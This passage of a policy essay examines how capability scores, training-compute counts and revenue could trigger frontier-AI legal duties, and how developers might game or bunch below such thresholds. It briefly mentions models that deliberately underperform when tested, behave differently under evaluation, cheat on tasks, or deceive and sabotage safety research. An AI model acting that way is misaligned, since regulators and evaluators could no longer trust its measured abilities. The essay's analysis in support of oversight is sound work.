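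The law could specify whether duties apply when a model's interval includes the threshold of 162. Duties would begin at a score of about 165 if the whole interval had to be above 162, but at about 159 if the interval only had to reach it. At 14 points a year, the best models take more than five months to gain those six points, so this choice could matter as much as the choice of threshold. Requiring the whole interval to be above 162 would also give developers little reason to help outsiders run more tests, because they would escape the duties whenever the evidence was thin.

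Time horizons are even less precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. An eight-hour working day and a full working week would both fall inside that interval if used as thresholds. Cotra does not take the 12 hours literally, because METR has few very long tasks and has had to estimate how long people would need for many of them.

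Anthropic had the same problem with its research threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated a speed-up of about two times at Anthropic and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times. In early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and a few days later it declared the threshold met. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's report and thought the company had already crossed it. Both readings were reasonable because the estimate was centred on the threshold.

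A model's score can also change after testing ends. Epoch AI estimates all models' scores together, so it warns that one model's score may shift slightly when results for others arrive. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150 in the September data and 152 in Epoch AI's later entry, *Claude Opus 4.5*. GPT-6 Astra first scored 166, then 169 in the November newsletter. Changes of method can also move scores. After September, Epoch AI adopted a new statistical model, which Barry (2026) recommends in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* for its better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Such revisions are good practice in research, but if scores triggered legal duties, a company could face new ones although neither its model nor the statute had changed, unless the statute fixed the score on a set date.

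### Tests wear out

Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 solved less than 10 percent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5, released that June, solved 88 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then announced 98 percent. A test is saturated when the best models do so well that their scores no longer show which is better. MMLU saturated years ago, and Dan Hendrycks, who helped create MMLU, also helped write a harder replacement, Humanity's Last Exam. According to Understanding AI, the best score on it had risen from 13 percent to 45 percent by the time Google released Gemini 3.1.

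When models saturate a test, a legal threshold set at a fixed score ends up covering nearly every new model, as the draft ban's 86 percent on MMLU would today. The test also can no longer show whether later models are more dangerous. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, so its successor could not score higher even if it were much more dangerous.

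Combining tests postpones the problem, because harder benchmarks can replace those that have become too easy without changing the index's scale. Someone still has to write the harder ones. Ho and colleagues also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since so few models have done well on them yet. The scale is therefore least reliable at the top, where a law on frontier models would place its threshold.

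METR has been running out of tasks as well. In May 2026 it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks cost more to write and much more to test on people, since a professional who spends two weeks on one has to be paid for two weeks. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

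Replacing the tests also changes the results for older models. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. GPT-5's original estimate was two hours and 17 minutes, so a 55 percent rise brings it to about three and a half hours. A law with a three-hour threshold would have started to cover GPT-5 that month, five months after its release.

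Equal proportional increases in a time horizon may also represent unequal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A regulator who saw a horizon grow tenfold would need to know where it started to judge how much more capable the model had become.

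### Tools, effort and refusals

A model on its own only produces text. To test it on long tasks, evaluators connect it to a scaffold, software that lets it run programs, read the results and try again. They also decide how many tokens it may use before they count the attempt as a failure. Both choices affect the score, so Heron's score is incomplete unless it is reported with the scaffold and token limit. For this reason, Ho and colleagues list several models with their reasoning settings. They also acknowledge that many of the outside results in their data come from different set-ups.

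METR deals with this by trying scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and choosing one before the main test. It then runs each task six times, looks for attempts in which the model cheated, and checks whether it had enough tokens. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR does not have the staff to test every notable model. A regulator that used scores as the trigger could not skip models, so it would need enough evaluators to test every candidate, or would have to rely on developers' own results and check a sample.

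Safety filters also affect a model's score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused some test questions that its filters had flagged. Evaluators could count a refusal as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. In tests by the company Artificial Analysis, the older model took over on about 8 percent of tasks. A buyer wants to know how the product performs with its filters on, but a regulator worried about theft of the model's weights needs the score with the filters off, since a thief could remove them. If the law did not specify which score applies, a company could get below the threshold by adding filters, even though a thief would still get the model's full abilities.

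As with reasoning time, the sensible legal test would use the strongest set-up that a determined attacker could afford. That set-up keeps improving after release as people write better scaffolds, so a model could cross a threshold without further training. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A model that deliberately underperforms when tested would defeat any of these measures.

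### General ability and particular dangers

General scores do help predict specific skills. Ho and colleagues found that their index accounted for 85 percent of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), more than most single benchmarks did. Models that are good at one kind of cognitive task tend to be good at others, so a high general score is a fair reason to examine a model more closely.

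A low general score is a poor reason to stop examining a model. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A general threshold of 165 would have covered Astra and left out Fable 5.1, despite its higher software engineering score. These differences are small compared with the intervals above, but Ho and colleagues found the same pattern more widely. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their general score predicted and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. A company could also focus its training on a dangerous skill that adds little to the general score.

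Epoch AI notes that highly specialised models may get low ECI scores despite being very capable in their own field. It has a separate index for cybersecurity, built partly from benchmarks that the general index does not use. A regulator concerned about cyberattacks should start from an index like this. For biological weapons, the nearest equivalent would be the laboratory trials that Anthropic found slow and hard to interpret.

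High scores can also overstate what a model can do in practice. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two models at the top of its index. METR gives a likely reason. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, while most jobs depend on colleagues, background knowledge and results that only a person can judge. But some harmful tasks resemble tests. Breaking into a server is well defined and has an obvious sign of success, so a benchmark may predict that danger better than it predicts office work.

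These results suggest using general scores to pick out models for closer examination, much as Heim and Koessler would use compute, and using tests for particular dangers to decide on costly safeguards. The companies' capability tiers already depend on tests for particular dangers, with the difficulties described earlier.

### Where the law already admits scores

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria that the Commission must consider:

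- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or related figures such as cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use
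- its reach in the EU market, presumed to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

The annex sets a numerical threshold for business users but not for benchmarks, so the Commission weighs test results as evidence when making a judgment. This suits uncertain measurements. If a model has a 44 percent chance of being above a given capability level, the Commission can consider its tools, autonomy and users rather than rely on the score alone. The drawback is that a developer cannot work out in advance whether the Commission will designate its model.

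The criteria may help less than they appear to with models trained on little compute. To be designated, a model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of high-impact models, and the Act defines high impact by comparison with the most advanced models. When Alibaba released Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, its score was about 13 points below the best, which put it roughly a year behind. Alibaba could therefore argue that the model was far from the frontier, even though it scored higher than a model trained with more than 40 times the EU's compute threshold.

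In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Maria Eriksson and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, reviewed about 100 studies of benchmarking. They found recurring problems, including test questions that leak into training data, poor documentation, and a failure to distinguish real differences from noise. They also criticised testing a model once, in isolation, when people will use it together with other software. These problems affect the evidence that Annex XIII invites, and a developer contesting a designation could cite the review against the Commission.

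In the United States, the Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to go further and base the definition of a frontier model on capability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency that tests AI models, would write the definition in consultation with industry and update it regularly. The definition would cover capabilities relevant to the risks the law addresses, which suggests testing for particular dangers rather than using a general index. By comparison, SB 53 only requires the state to reassess its definition each year.

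The proposal rightly gives the job of replacing worn-out tests to an agency, which can act faster than a legislature. But it also leaves the agency the hardest choice, the level of ability at which duties begin. One option is a moving threshold set a year behind the best model, as in the definition by Brundage and colleagues. A year of progress is about 14 ECI points, so the threshold would have been about 148.5 on 1 September 2026. By my count, around 50 models in Epoch AI's data were above it, including several sizes of the same product. That is too many to test intensively, but manageable if developers only have to publish a safety framework.

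*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes keeping a compute threshold as the trigger and using evaluation scores to adjust it. The threshold would be lowered when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. Developers could still tell before training whether the law would apply, and errors in the scores would affect only the periodic revision of the threshold. The paper does not specify which evaluations to use, and it recommends a substantial safety margin until evaluations improve.

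Training Grok 3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen model scored better and, if Alibaba used as many as 100 trillion tokens, took about 1.8 × 10^24, less than a two-hundredth as much. A threshold low enough to catch the Qwen model would also cover many small developers whose models are less capable. Sacks raised the same objection to a threshold several times higher.

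## Which triggers are easiest to game?

The comparison so far has mostly assumed that developers train and test their models the same way whether or not a law depends on the result. Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target, is a reason to doubt this. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point in 1975 about monetary policy, where long-standing statistical patterns broke down when the authorities tried to steer the economy by them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) quotes a blunter version from Jón Danielsson: "Any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes."

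Some measures stay reliable even after they become targets. The limit on lead in children's products is one, because a manufacturer can hardly lower the reading without removing lead. The triggers for AI rules are proxies for danger, so a developer may be able to change the reading without reducing the danger. How easily it can do so depends on who controls the trigger's definition, who produces the evidence and who can check it.

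### Declaring, denying or rewriting a stage

When a company defines a capability stage and judges whether its own models have reached it, it can declare the stage early if that benefits it, or deny having reached it if a declaration would bring duties. It can also change the definition as its models get close. OpenAI might have gained from declaring AGI early under its contract with Microsoft, but it never declared it under that contract, so the worry about early declarations rests on incentives alone. False denials are hard to document because outsiders would usually need the company's test results to disprove them.

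Disputes about what a trigger means leave more public evidence. In early 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had treated as High in cybersecurity. The safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, says the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that threshold. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards against high-risk models that act deceptively, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards, in violation of California's SB 53. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous." It pointed to the safety report, which defined more narrowly when the safeguards apply.

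Both sides accepted the High label but disagreed about what it required. OpenAI had written the requirement, and it published its clarification along with the model.

The order of events is the best evidence of whether a revision was honest or made in bad faith. Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, raises its threshold for help with biological weapons a month before release. If staff proposed the change before anyone had tested Heron, and their reason would apply to any model, the change is probably honest. If they proposed it after seeing results that put Heron over the old threshold, it looks much worse, however good the reason sounds. The company's record also helps, because honest corrections should sometimes make a rule stricter. A series of changes that all lighten the duties on the next model is suspicious. A public log of revisions, such as Anthropic's,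 shows the direction of each change, but only internal drafts and emails would show what staff knew when they proposed it.

The evidence on whether OpenAI gamed the rule is mixed. The narrower reading appeared alongside the model it affected and reduced the company's duties. But OpenAI had rated the model High without proof that it deserved the rating, which a company trying to avoid safeguards would be unlikely to do. A dated memo showing how OpenAI understood the rule before it tested the model would do much to settle the question.

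Regulators also revise definitions, and the European Commission did so openly in 2025. In April, its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed to presume that a model able to generate text or images was general-purpose if its training compute exceeded 10^22 FLOP. Three months later, its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) raised the threshold to 10^23. The Commission explained that its examples below 10^23 had been research models from non-commercial groups, which it considered unrepresentative. It published the calculations for eight remaining models, one of which still falls below the new threshold. Anyone can check these calculations or object that the choice of examples determined the threshold.

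New York's RAISE Act partly addresses companies' revisions to their safety frameworks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the text of the 2026 amendments, requires a large developer that redacts part of its framework to keep the full version for five years. As in California, the developer has 30 days to publish and justify a material change. But the justification can come after the change, and the ban on misleading statements exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. A stronger rule would require developers to file their definitions before testing begins, and require each model to be judged by the definition on file when its testing began.

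### Which operations count

A legislature or regulator defines a compute trigger, so a developer cannot simply reinterpret it. But the developer still counts the compute, and "the compute used to train a model" is somewhat ambiguous.

Distillation causes the largest disagreement. A developer uses a large model, the teacher, to produce answers and then trains a smaller model, the student, on them. The student gets much of the teacher's ability with far less computation than learning the same things from ordinary text would take. Developers have a good commercial reason to do this because small models are cheaper to run. But if only the student's own training counts, distillation also lets a capable model stay below a compute threshold.

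Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest that regulators assume compute savings of up to about tenfold. Part of their evidence is that distilled models are often much smaller than their teacher models, which does not establish that they are equally capable. They also report a direct comparison in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute. At that rate, an ability that normally takes 10^26 FLOP would take 4 × 10^25, which is still below California's threshold.

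They also describe a developer that trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only the student distilled from it. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* gives a European version in which the company keeps the teacher off the EU market, but points out that the Commission could still classify the student on other evidence, such as benchmarks. Both examples are hypothetical. Casper and colleagues cite a real case, DeepSeek's V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the cost of training R1, a model that DeepSeek had partly distilled into V3. The omission shows how a narrow count can make a project look cheap, but it isn't evidence of evasion, because the budget figure had nothing to do with a legal threshold.

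Smaller disputes can matter just as much near a threshold. To save memory, developers sometimes have their chips repeat calculations instead of storing the results. Training requires six operations per parameter for each token, two of which are for reading the token, so repeating all the reading would add a third to the total. Heron's count would rise from 9.7 × 10^25 to 1.29 × 10^26. The EU's guidelines exclude these repeats, but Casper and colleagues think excluding them invites gaming. New York's definition doesn't mention them.

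People also disagree about fine-tuning. New York counts all the fine-tuning a developer does. Pistillo and Villalobos would count it only when it adds up to more than 15 percent of the original training compute, because smaller amounts rarely improve a model's general abilities detectably. In an earlier example, an update of 4 × 10^24 FLOP took Heron over California's threshold. That was only about 4 percent of Heron's original training compute, so under their rule Heron would have stayed below the threshold. Their rule spares the many people who make small changes to existing models, but some small changes add a dangerous skill.

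### How Europe counts cumulative compute

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to cumulative compute. The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Its 2025 guidelines give examples of what to include and leave out.

| Counts towards the total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
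| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any models whose weights the developer merges into the new one | Training a teacher model used in distillation |
| | Failed experiments and research that only teaches the staff something |

The exclusion for teacher models is hard to reconcile with the general rule, since a teacher's training contributes to what the student model can do. The April draft had no such exclusion, and Casper and colleagues read it as counting teachers.

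Suppose Heron has 400 billion parameters, and its developer has it write 10 trillion tokens of private training text for a student, Egret, with 40 billion parameters. The count for Egret is

training Egret: 6 × (4 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

writing the text: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is 1.04 × 10^25, just above the EU's threshold, even though none of the 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP spent on training Heron counts. If the developer published the text, the second line would drop out and Egret's total would fall to 2.4 × 10^24, although the model would be the same. Publishing would give rivals the same training material, which is some deterrent. Casper and colleagues suggest a better deterrent, which is to keep counting resources that the developer itself released shortly before the project, for example within six months.

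Egret might be covered anyway. The guidelines mention distillation in a passage that treats a developer's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law-firm blog, reads them as counting the original model's compute for distilled versions. That reading seems to conflict with the annex, which explicitly excludes the compute used to train the teacher. The guidelines are not binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. Even under the stricter reading, a company that distilled somebody else's model might still be able to exclude the teacher's compute.

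The guidelines also allow for error. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), which compares the draft and final versions, notes that an estimate must now be accurate to within 30 percent. The draft had presumed approximations valid if they changed the result by less than 5 percent. A developer could therefore report 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true total was nearly 1.3 × 10^25. The developer must document its assumptions, so the Commission could later ask why every approximation lowered the total.

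### What New York lost

According to JD Supra's summary, New York's original law explicitly covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler use, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the law could cover a distilled model trained with about a fourteenth of the compute in the main threshold.

The March 2026 amendments removed this distillation provision and the $100 million minimum for a frontier model's compute cost, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. Removing the minimum closed a gap for training runs between 10^26 and about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cost less than $100 million at those same prices. But removing the distillation provision opened a larger gap, because a student model now counts as a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

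The loss is smaller when a company distils its own frontier model. The teacher remains covered, and a large developer must still send the state regular summaries of the risks of its internal use. The state could also argue that the student is a "substantially modified version" of the teacher and needs its own report on release, although large developers' own frameworks set out how they decide what is substantial. A company that distils someone else's model has no covered teacher of its own, and the amended law may not apply to the company at all. The original law would have covered such a company only if it had also spent more than $100 million on compute in total.

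New York's old provision would have been difficult to enforce because the state would have had to show that the student model learned from a frontier model and had similar capabilities. A company that had trained on a rival's outputs without permission would be unlikely to admit it. Still, the provision gave the state grounds to ask. Illinois copied California's definition, and the Center for Data Innovation notes that a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives does the same, so neither would fill the gap.

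### Who checks the total

Developers mostly report their own figures. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on self-reported compute, with no independent technical way to verify it. This missing safeguard doesn't prove that anyone has cheated.

A developer that reported a badly false total would still risk being caught. Cloud companies keep records of chips, hours and electricity, and Heim and Koessler suggest using them to verify what developers report. Software can already distinguish AI training from other computing with 95 percent accuracy when customers cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Cloud records also don't cover a developer that owns its data centres. Chips that securely count their own operations would help in that case, but Ansari cites estimates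 that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

### Scores can be too low as well as too high

The best-documented gaming of AI tests has pushed scores up, because high scores attract customers. One method is to train a model on the test questions. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote new questions in the style of a popular school-mathematics benchmark. Several model families did noticeably worse on the new questions, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models at the time did about equally well on both.

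Selective reporting is another way to game a trigger. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high ranking for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version it released to the public. LMArena's operators said Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected, and they tightened the policy.

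A score trigger would reverse the incentive, since a low score would free the developer from duties. Suppose Heron can answer 80 percent of all possible questions about a dangerous skill, and duties begin at 78 percent. If its developer runs five different 200-question tests and reports only the lowest score, that score will average about 77 percent, even though the developer has not falsified anything. A regulator could prevent this by requiring developers to report every result, or by naming the test in advance.

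Weak testing is harder to prevent. A developer can give the model too little time, poor tools or clumsy instructions, and report an accurate score for a bad test. Anthropic has admitted that some of its early tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. There is no sign that this was deliberate, but an outsider who saw only the score could not have known either way. Models may also behave differently during testing than in ordinary use, so even a careful and honest test can understate the danger.

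A company can't easily tell customers that its model is the best available for programming while telling the regulator that it is mediocre. This market check works much less well for dangerous skills than for general ability, because companies don't advertise a model's ability to design pathogens. Once a company releases a model, outsiders can also repeat the tests, but before then they depend on the developer for access.

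European law already gives developers a reason to want low benchmark scores. A developer that contests the EU's presumption of systemic risk can use benchmark results, or forecasts of them, as evidence. The European Commission allows this even though in April 2025 it called benchmarks "too immature" to be reliable criteria for deciding which models are general-purpose. Its guidelines do make gaming harder. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the case, and the Commission can reverse its decision if the evidence proves misleading. It also will not exempt a model because of safety measures such as filters.

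### Comparing the triggers

The table rates faking a compute total separately from lawfully keeping it low through distillation, because the two differ greatly in difficulty. It also includes revenue, which California and New York use to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. Revenue is clearly recorded in companies' accounts, and New York counts affiliates' revenue too, so moving a model to a small subsidiary would not avoid the threshold there. The ratings are judgements based on who controls the definition and the evidence.

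| Trigger | Likeliest form of gaming | Ease of manipulation | Ease of detection | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage that the company defines and judges | Reinterpreting the stage, or denying that a model has reached it | High | Low for denials, higher for published changes | Disputed case over GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Stage that a public body certifies | Withholding test results | Medium | Medium, if the body can test unreleased models | Incentives only |
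| Score from the developer's own tests | Weak testing or selective reporting | High | Low before release | Selective reporting on a leaderboard, and weak tests without signs of intent |
| Score from outside tests | Training to the test | Medium | Medium, because new questions can expose it | Some models did worse on new questions |
| Training compute, by a false total | Understating the operations used | Low to medium | Medium with cloud records, low in private data centres | Incentives only |
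| Training compute, by distillation | Leaving the teacher's training out of the count | High where the rules allow it | Low if the teacher stays private | Distillation is common, but its use for evasion is hypothetical |
| Annual revenue | Moving the model to another company | Low where affiliates count | High | Incentives only |

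## What happens just above and just below a threshold?

A developer can avoid a duty that starts at a threshold by stopping training a little early, without misreporting anything or bending a definition. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of complying and the value of the training given up. Economists have studied the same choice in taxes and employment law.

### Notches, kinks and bunching

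A notch is a point where the total burden jumps. California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is one, and the US Gas Guzzler Tax, which applies to cars that burn a lot of fuel, has several. According to *Car notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012), the tax is $4,500 on a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon and $5,400 on one rated at 14.4. At a kink, only the rate changes. If an income tax rises from 20 to 40 percent above some level, the tax on the next dollar is 20 cents higher and the tax on earlier dollars stays the same.

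Suppose that each extra 1 percent of training compute is worth $2 million to a developer after it has paid for the chips, and that crossing the line costs $10 million in testing, paperwork and delay. Both figures are invented. If a developer plans a model x percent above the line, going ahead instead of stopping at the line gains it, in millions of dollars,

2x − 10

which is negative whenever x is below 5. Heron's sibling, the invented model at 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP, is 3 percent over. Its last 3 percent of training is worth $6 million and brings a $10 million duty, so the developer is $4 million better off stopping at the line.

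If every developer faced these figures, models would cluster at or just below 10^26 FLOP, and none would fall between 10^26 and 1.05 × 10^26. The public would get the sibling, which would be almost as capable but would not have gone through the tests. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, the middle estimate used earlier, about 17 days of progress in methods would make up for a 5 percent cut in compute.

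A graduated duty removes the gap. In the last column below, the duty is zero at the threshold and rises by $0.4 million for each 1 percent above it, reaching the same $10 million at 25 percent above.

| Planned compute above the line | Value of the excess | Gain from crossing, stepped duty | Gain from crossing, graduated duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 million | −$8 million | $1.6 million |
| 3% | $6 million | −$4 million | $4.8 million |
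| 5% | $10 million | 0 | $8 million |
| 10% | $20 million | $10 million | $16 million |
| 25% | $50 million | $40 million | $40 million |

The kink created by the graduated duty can also change behaviour. In practice, each additional percent is worth a little less than the one before, and a developer for whom the next percent is worth only $0.3 million would now stop at the threshold. But a developer with a good reason to train a slightly larger model would not face a sudden jump in cost.

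Economists call an excess of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold bunching. To measure it, they count the cases at each value, fit a smooth curve to the counts away from the threshold, and use the curve to predict how many cases there would be near it without the rule. The excess is

B = Σ (nⱼ − n̂ⱼ)

where nⱼ is the actual count at value j, n̂ⱼ is the predicted count, and the sum covers the values just on the favourable side. A shortage of cases on the other side is a further sign of a notch.

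A lack of bunching is harder to interpret, because the cost of adjusting may stop people from moving even when they would otherwise gain from it. Gelber, Jones and Sacks (2013) estimate this cost from the change in bunching at a kink after the incentives there change. A developer that booked its chips a year ahead may similarly train past a new threshold even though it would have preferred to stop.

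### Evidence from French firms and American cars

Many French employment duties begin at 50 workers. A firm of that size must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, form a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and send the government details of its employment contracts every month. Laying off ten or more people at once also becomes more expensive. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to study how firms respond. Its main estimates are based on manufacturing, which has about 200,000 firms.

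On logarithmic scales, the number of firms normally falls with size in nearly a straight line. In the French data, the number bulges just below 50 workers, drops sharply at 50, and then resumes the line at a lower level. About 12 percent of firms with 49 workers had the same number the following year, compared with 4 percent of firms with 47 and 2 percent of firms with 52. According to the model that Garicano and colleagues fitted, a firm that outgrows 49 workers has no reason to settle below about 59, which leaves a gap like the one above 10^26.

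They estimate that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. The cost jumps at the threshold by only about a fifth of one worker's annual wage, and the rest builds up as the firm grows. They put the loss to the French economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. But these losses come from all the duties together, including what the largest firms pay, so a graduated version that raised labour costs by as much could have done much of the same damage.

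Later work disputes how much of the pattern is real. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, a policy brief by Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), concludes that a significant proportion of companies understate their size. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* finds that the peak at 49 and the lasting drop after it appear in the sizes that employers declare for tax, but not when researchers rebuild each firm's size from individual workers' social security records.

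Garicano and colleagues also tried data compiled from workers' records and still found a jump at 50, though a less clear one. They argued that their estimate was robust because it depends mainly on the lasting drop and less on the peak. That defence doesn't help much if false declarations also produced the drop. The 2.3 percent figure is therefore in some doubt, but the threshold clearly changed either what firms did or what they reported. Since AI developers mostly report their own compute, a cluster of totals just below 10^26 could likewise mean either that they had used less compute in training or that they had left some of it out of their count.

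Fuel-economy ratings are harder to misstate. They come from a standard test, and US rules make automakers average the results of every valid test, so they can't rerun it and report only the best result. Sallee and Slemrod examined 1,221 ratings of taxed cars from 1991 to 2009. The tax rises when a rating falls below a number ending in .5, so a car rated just at .5 gets the lower tax and one rated at .4 gets the higher tax. Without manipulation, the two endings should be about equally common, but 150 ratings ended in .5 and 99 ended in .4. A split like that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

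To check that the bunching wasn't an engineering quirk, Sallee and Slemrod looked at cars efficient enough to escape the tax and at light trucks, which are exempt. Neither group bunched. Among taxed cars, models with higher sales were more likely to be on the lower-tax side of a threshold, which fits if a modification has a fixed cost that the maker can spread over more vehicles. Makers can use lower-friction lubricants, small aerodynamic parts or a gearbox that forces the driver from first gear to fourth at certain speeds. Some of these changes save a little fuel, but Sallee and Slemrod calculate that the adjustments cost society more than they are worth.

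The Gas Guzzler Tax rises to $7,700 in 11 steps, none larger than $1,300, yet automakers still bunched their cars' fuel economy ratings just on the lower-tax side of the steps. Smaller steps give people less reason to avoid them, but a manufacturer that can change a rating by a tenth of a mile per gallon may find even a small tax increase worth avoiding.

Notches can also lead to new products. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, manufacturers began selling a panel truck with upholstered seats in the back and glass windows instead of panels. In Indonesia, where motorcycles had a tax advantage over cars, makers developed a three-wheeled motorcycle that seated up to eight passengers.

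### Nvidia's chips for China

The closest case in AI involves hardware. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded a limit on computing speed and could transfer data to and from other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both criteria. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed just as fast but transferred data at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a similarly modified version of the newer H100, with the data transfer rate cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second.

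Nvidia acted legally and openly. The rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so the company could give up whichever feature its customers would miss least. Slow links between chips hinder training, where thousands of chips must share results, but engineers can partly work around this. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model that beat GPT-4 on standard tests.

In October 2023 the government removed the data-exchange condition and rewrote the measure. The new one multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value it works on. For the A800 this gives

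312 × 16 = 4,992

which is above the new main limit of 4,800. A second measure divides the result by the chip's area, so that a company can't avoid the limit by selling several small, dense chips in place of a large one. Chips with less computing power also came under control if they were dense enough.

Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. Its score was 2,368 (148 × 16), just over 1 percent below 2,400, where one of the lower limits began, and its density was low enough to avoid the others. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line, she would control it the next day. The government did not require licences for the H20 until April 2025.

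The Nvidia case is stronger evidence than the car study in one respect, because the reason Nvidia cut the link speed is clear without statistics. But it is a weaker guide to training thresholds. A company can't sell a blocked chip in China at all, whereas a developer whose model crosses 10^26 FLOP takes on some duties but can still sell it. Few companies would redesign a product to avoid writing a safety framework, but they might do so to avoid a ban or a rule that made them wait for approval.

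### Do AI models bunch below the compute thresholds?

There are too few models to tell whether they cluster just below a threshold. By Epoch AI's count in mid-2025, roughly 50 models had used an amount of training compute between the EU's threshold and California's, though some of them may not have exceeded the EU's. If those models were spread evenly over the tenfold range, about one would fall within 5 percent below California's threshold. Four or more would be suspicious, since chance would produce that many only about 3 percent of the time.

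Finding four would require accurate totals, but many developers don't publish them, and Epoch AI's estimates are far too rough to show a 5 percent adjustment. Most of those models also date from before the duties applied, so their developers had little reason to stay below the threshold.

The public figures for models near the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP don't look like bunching. By the usual formula, training two large Chinese models of 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, took about 3.0 × 10^24 and 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Both are less than half the threshold, much lower than a company would need to go to avoid the rule. A shortage of chips and a preference for designs that cost less to train are more likely explanations.

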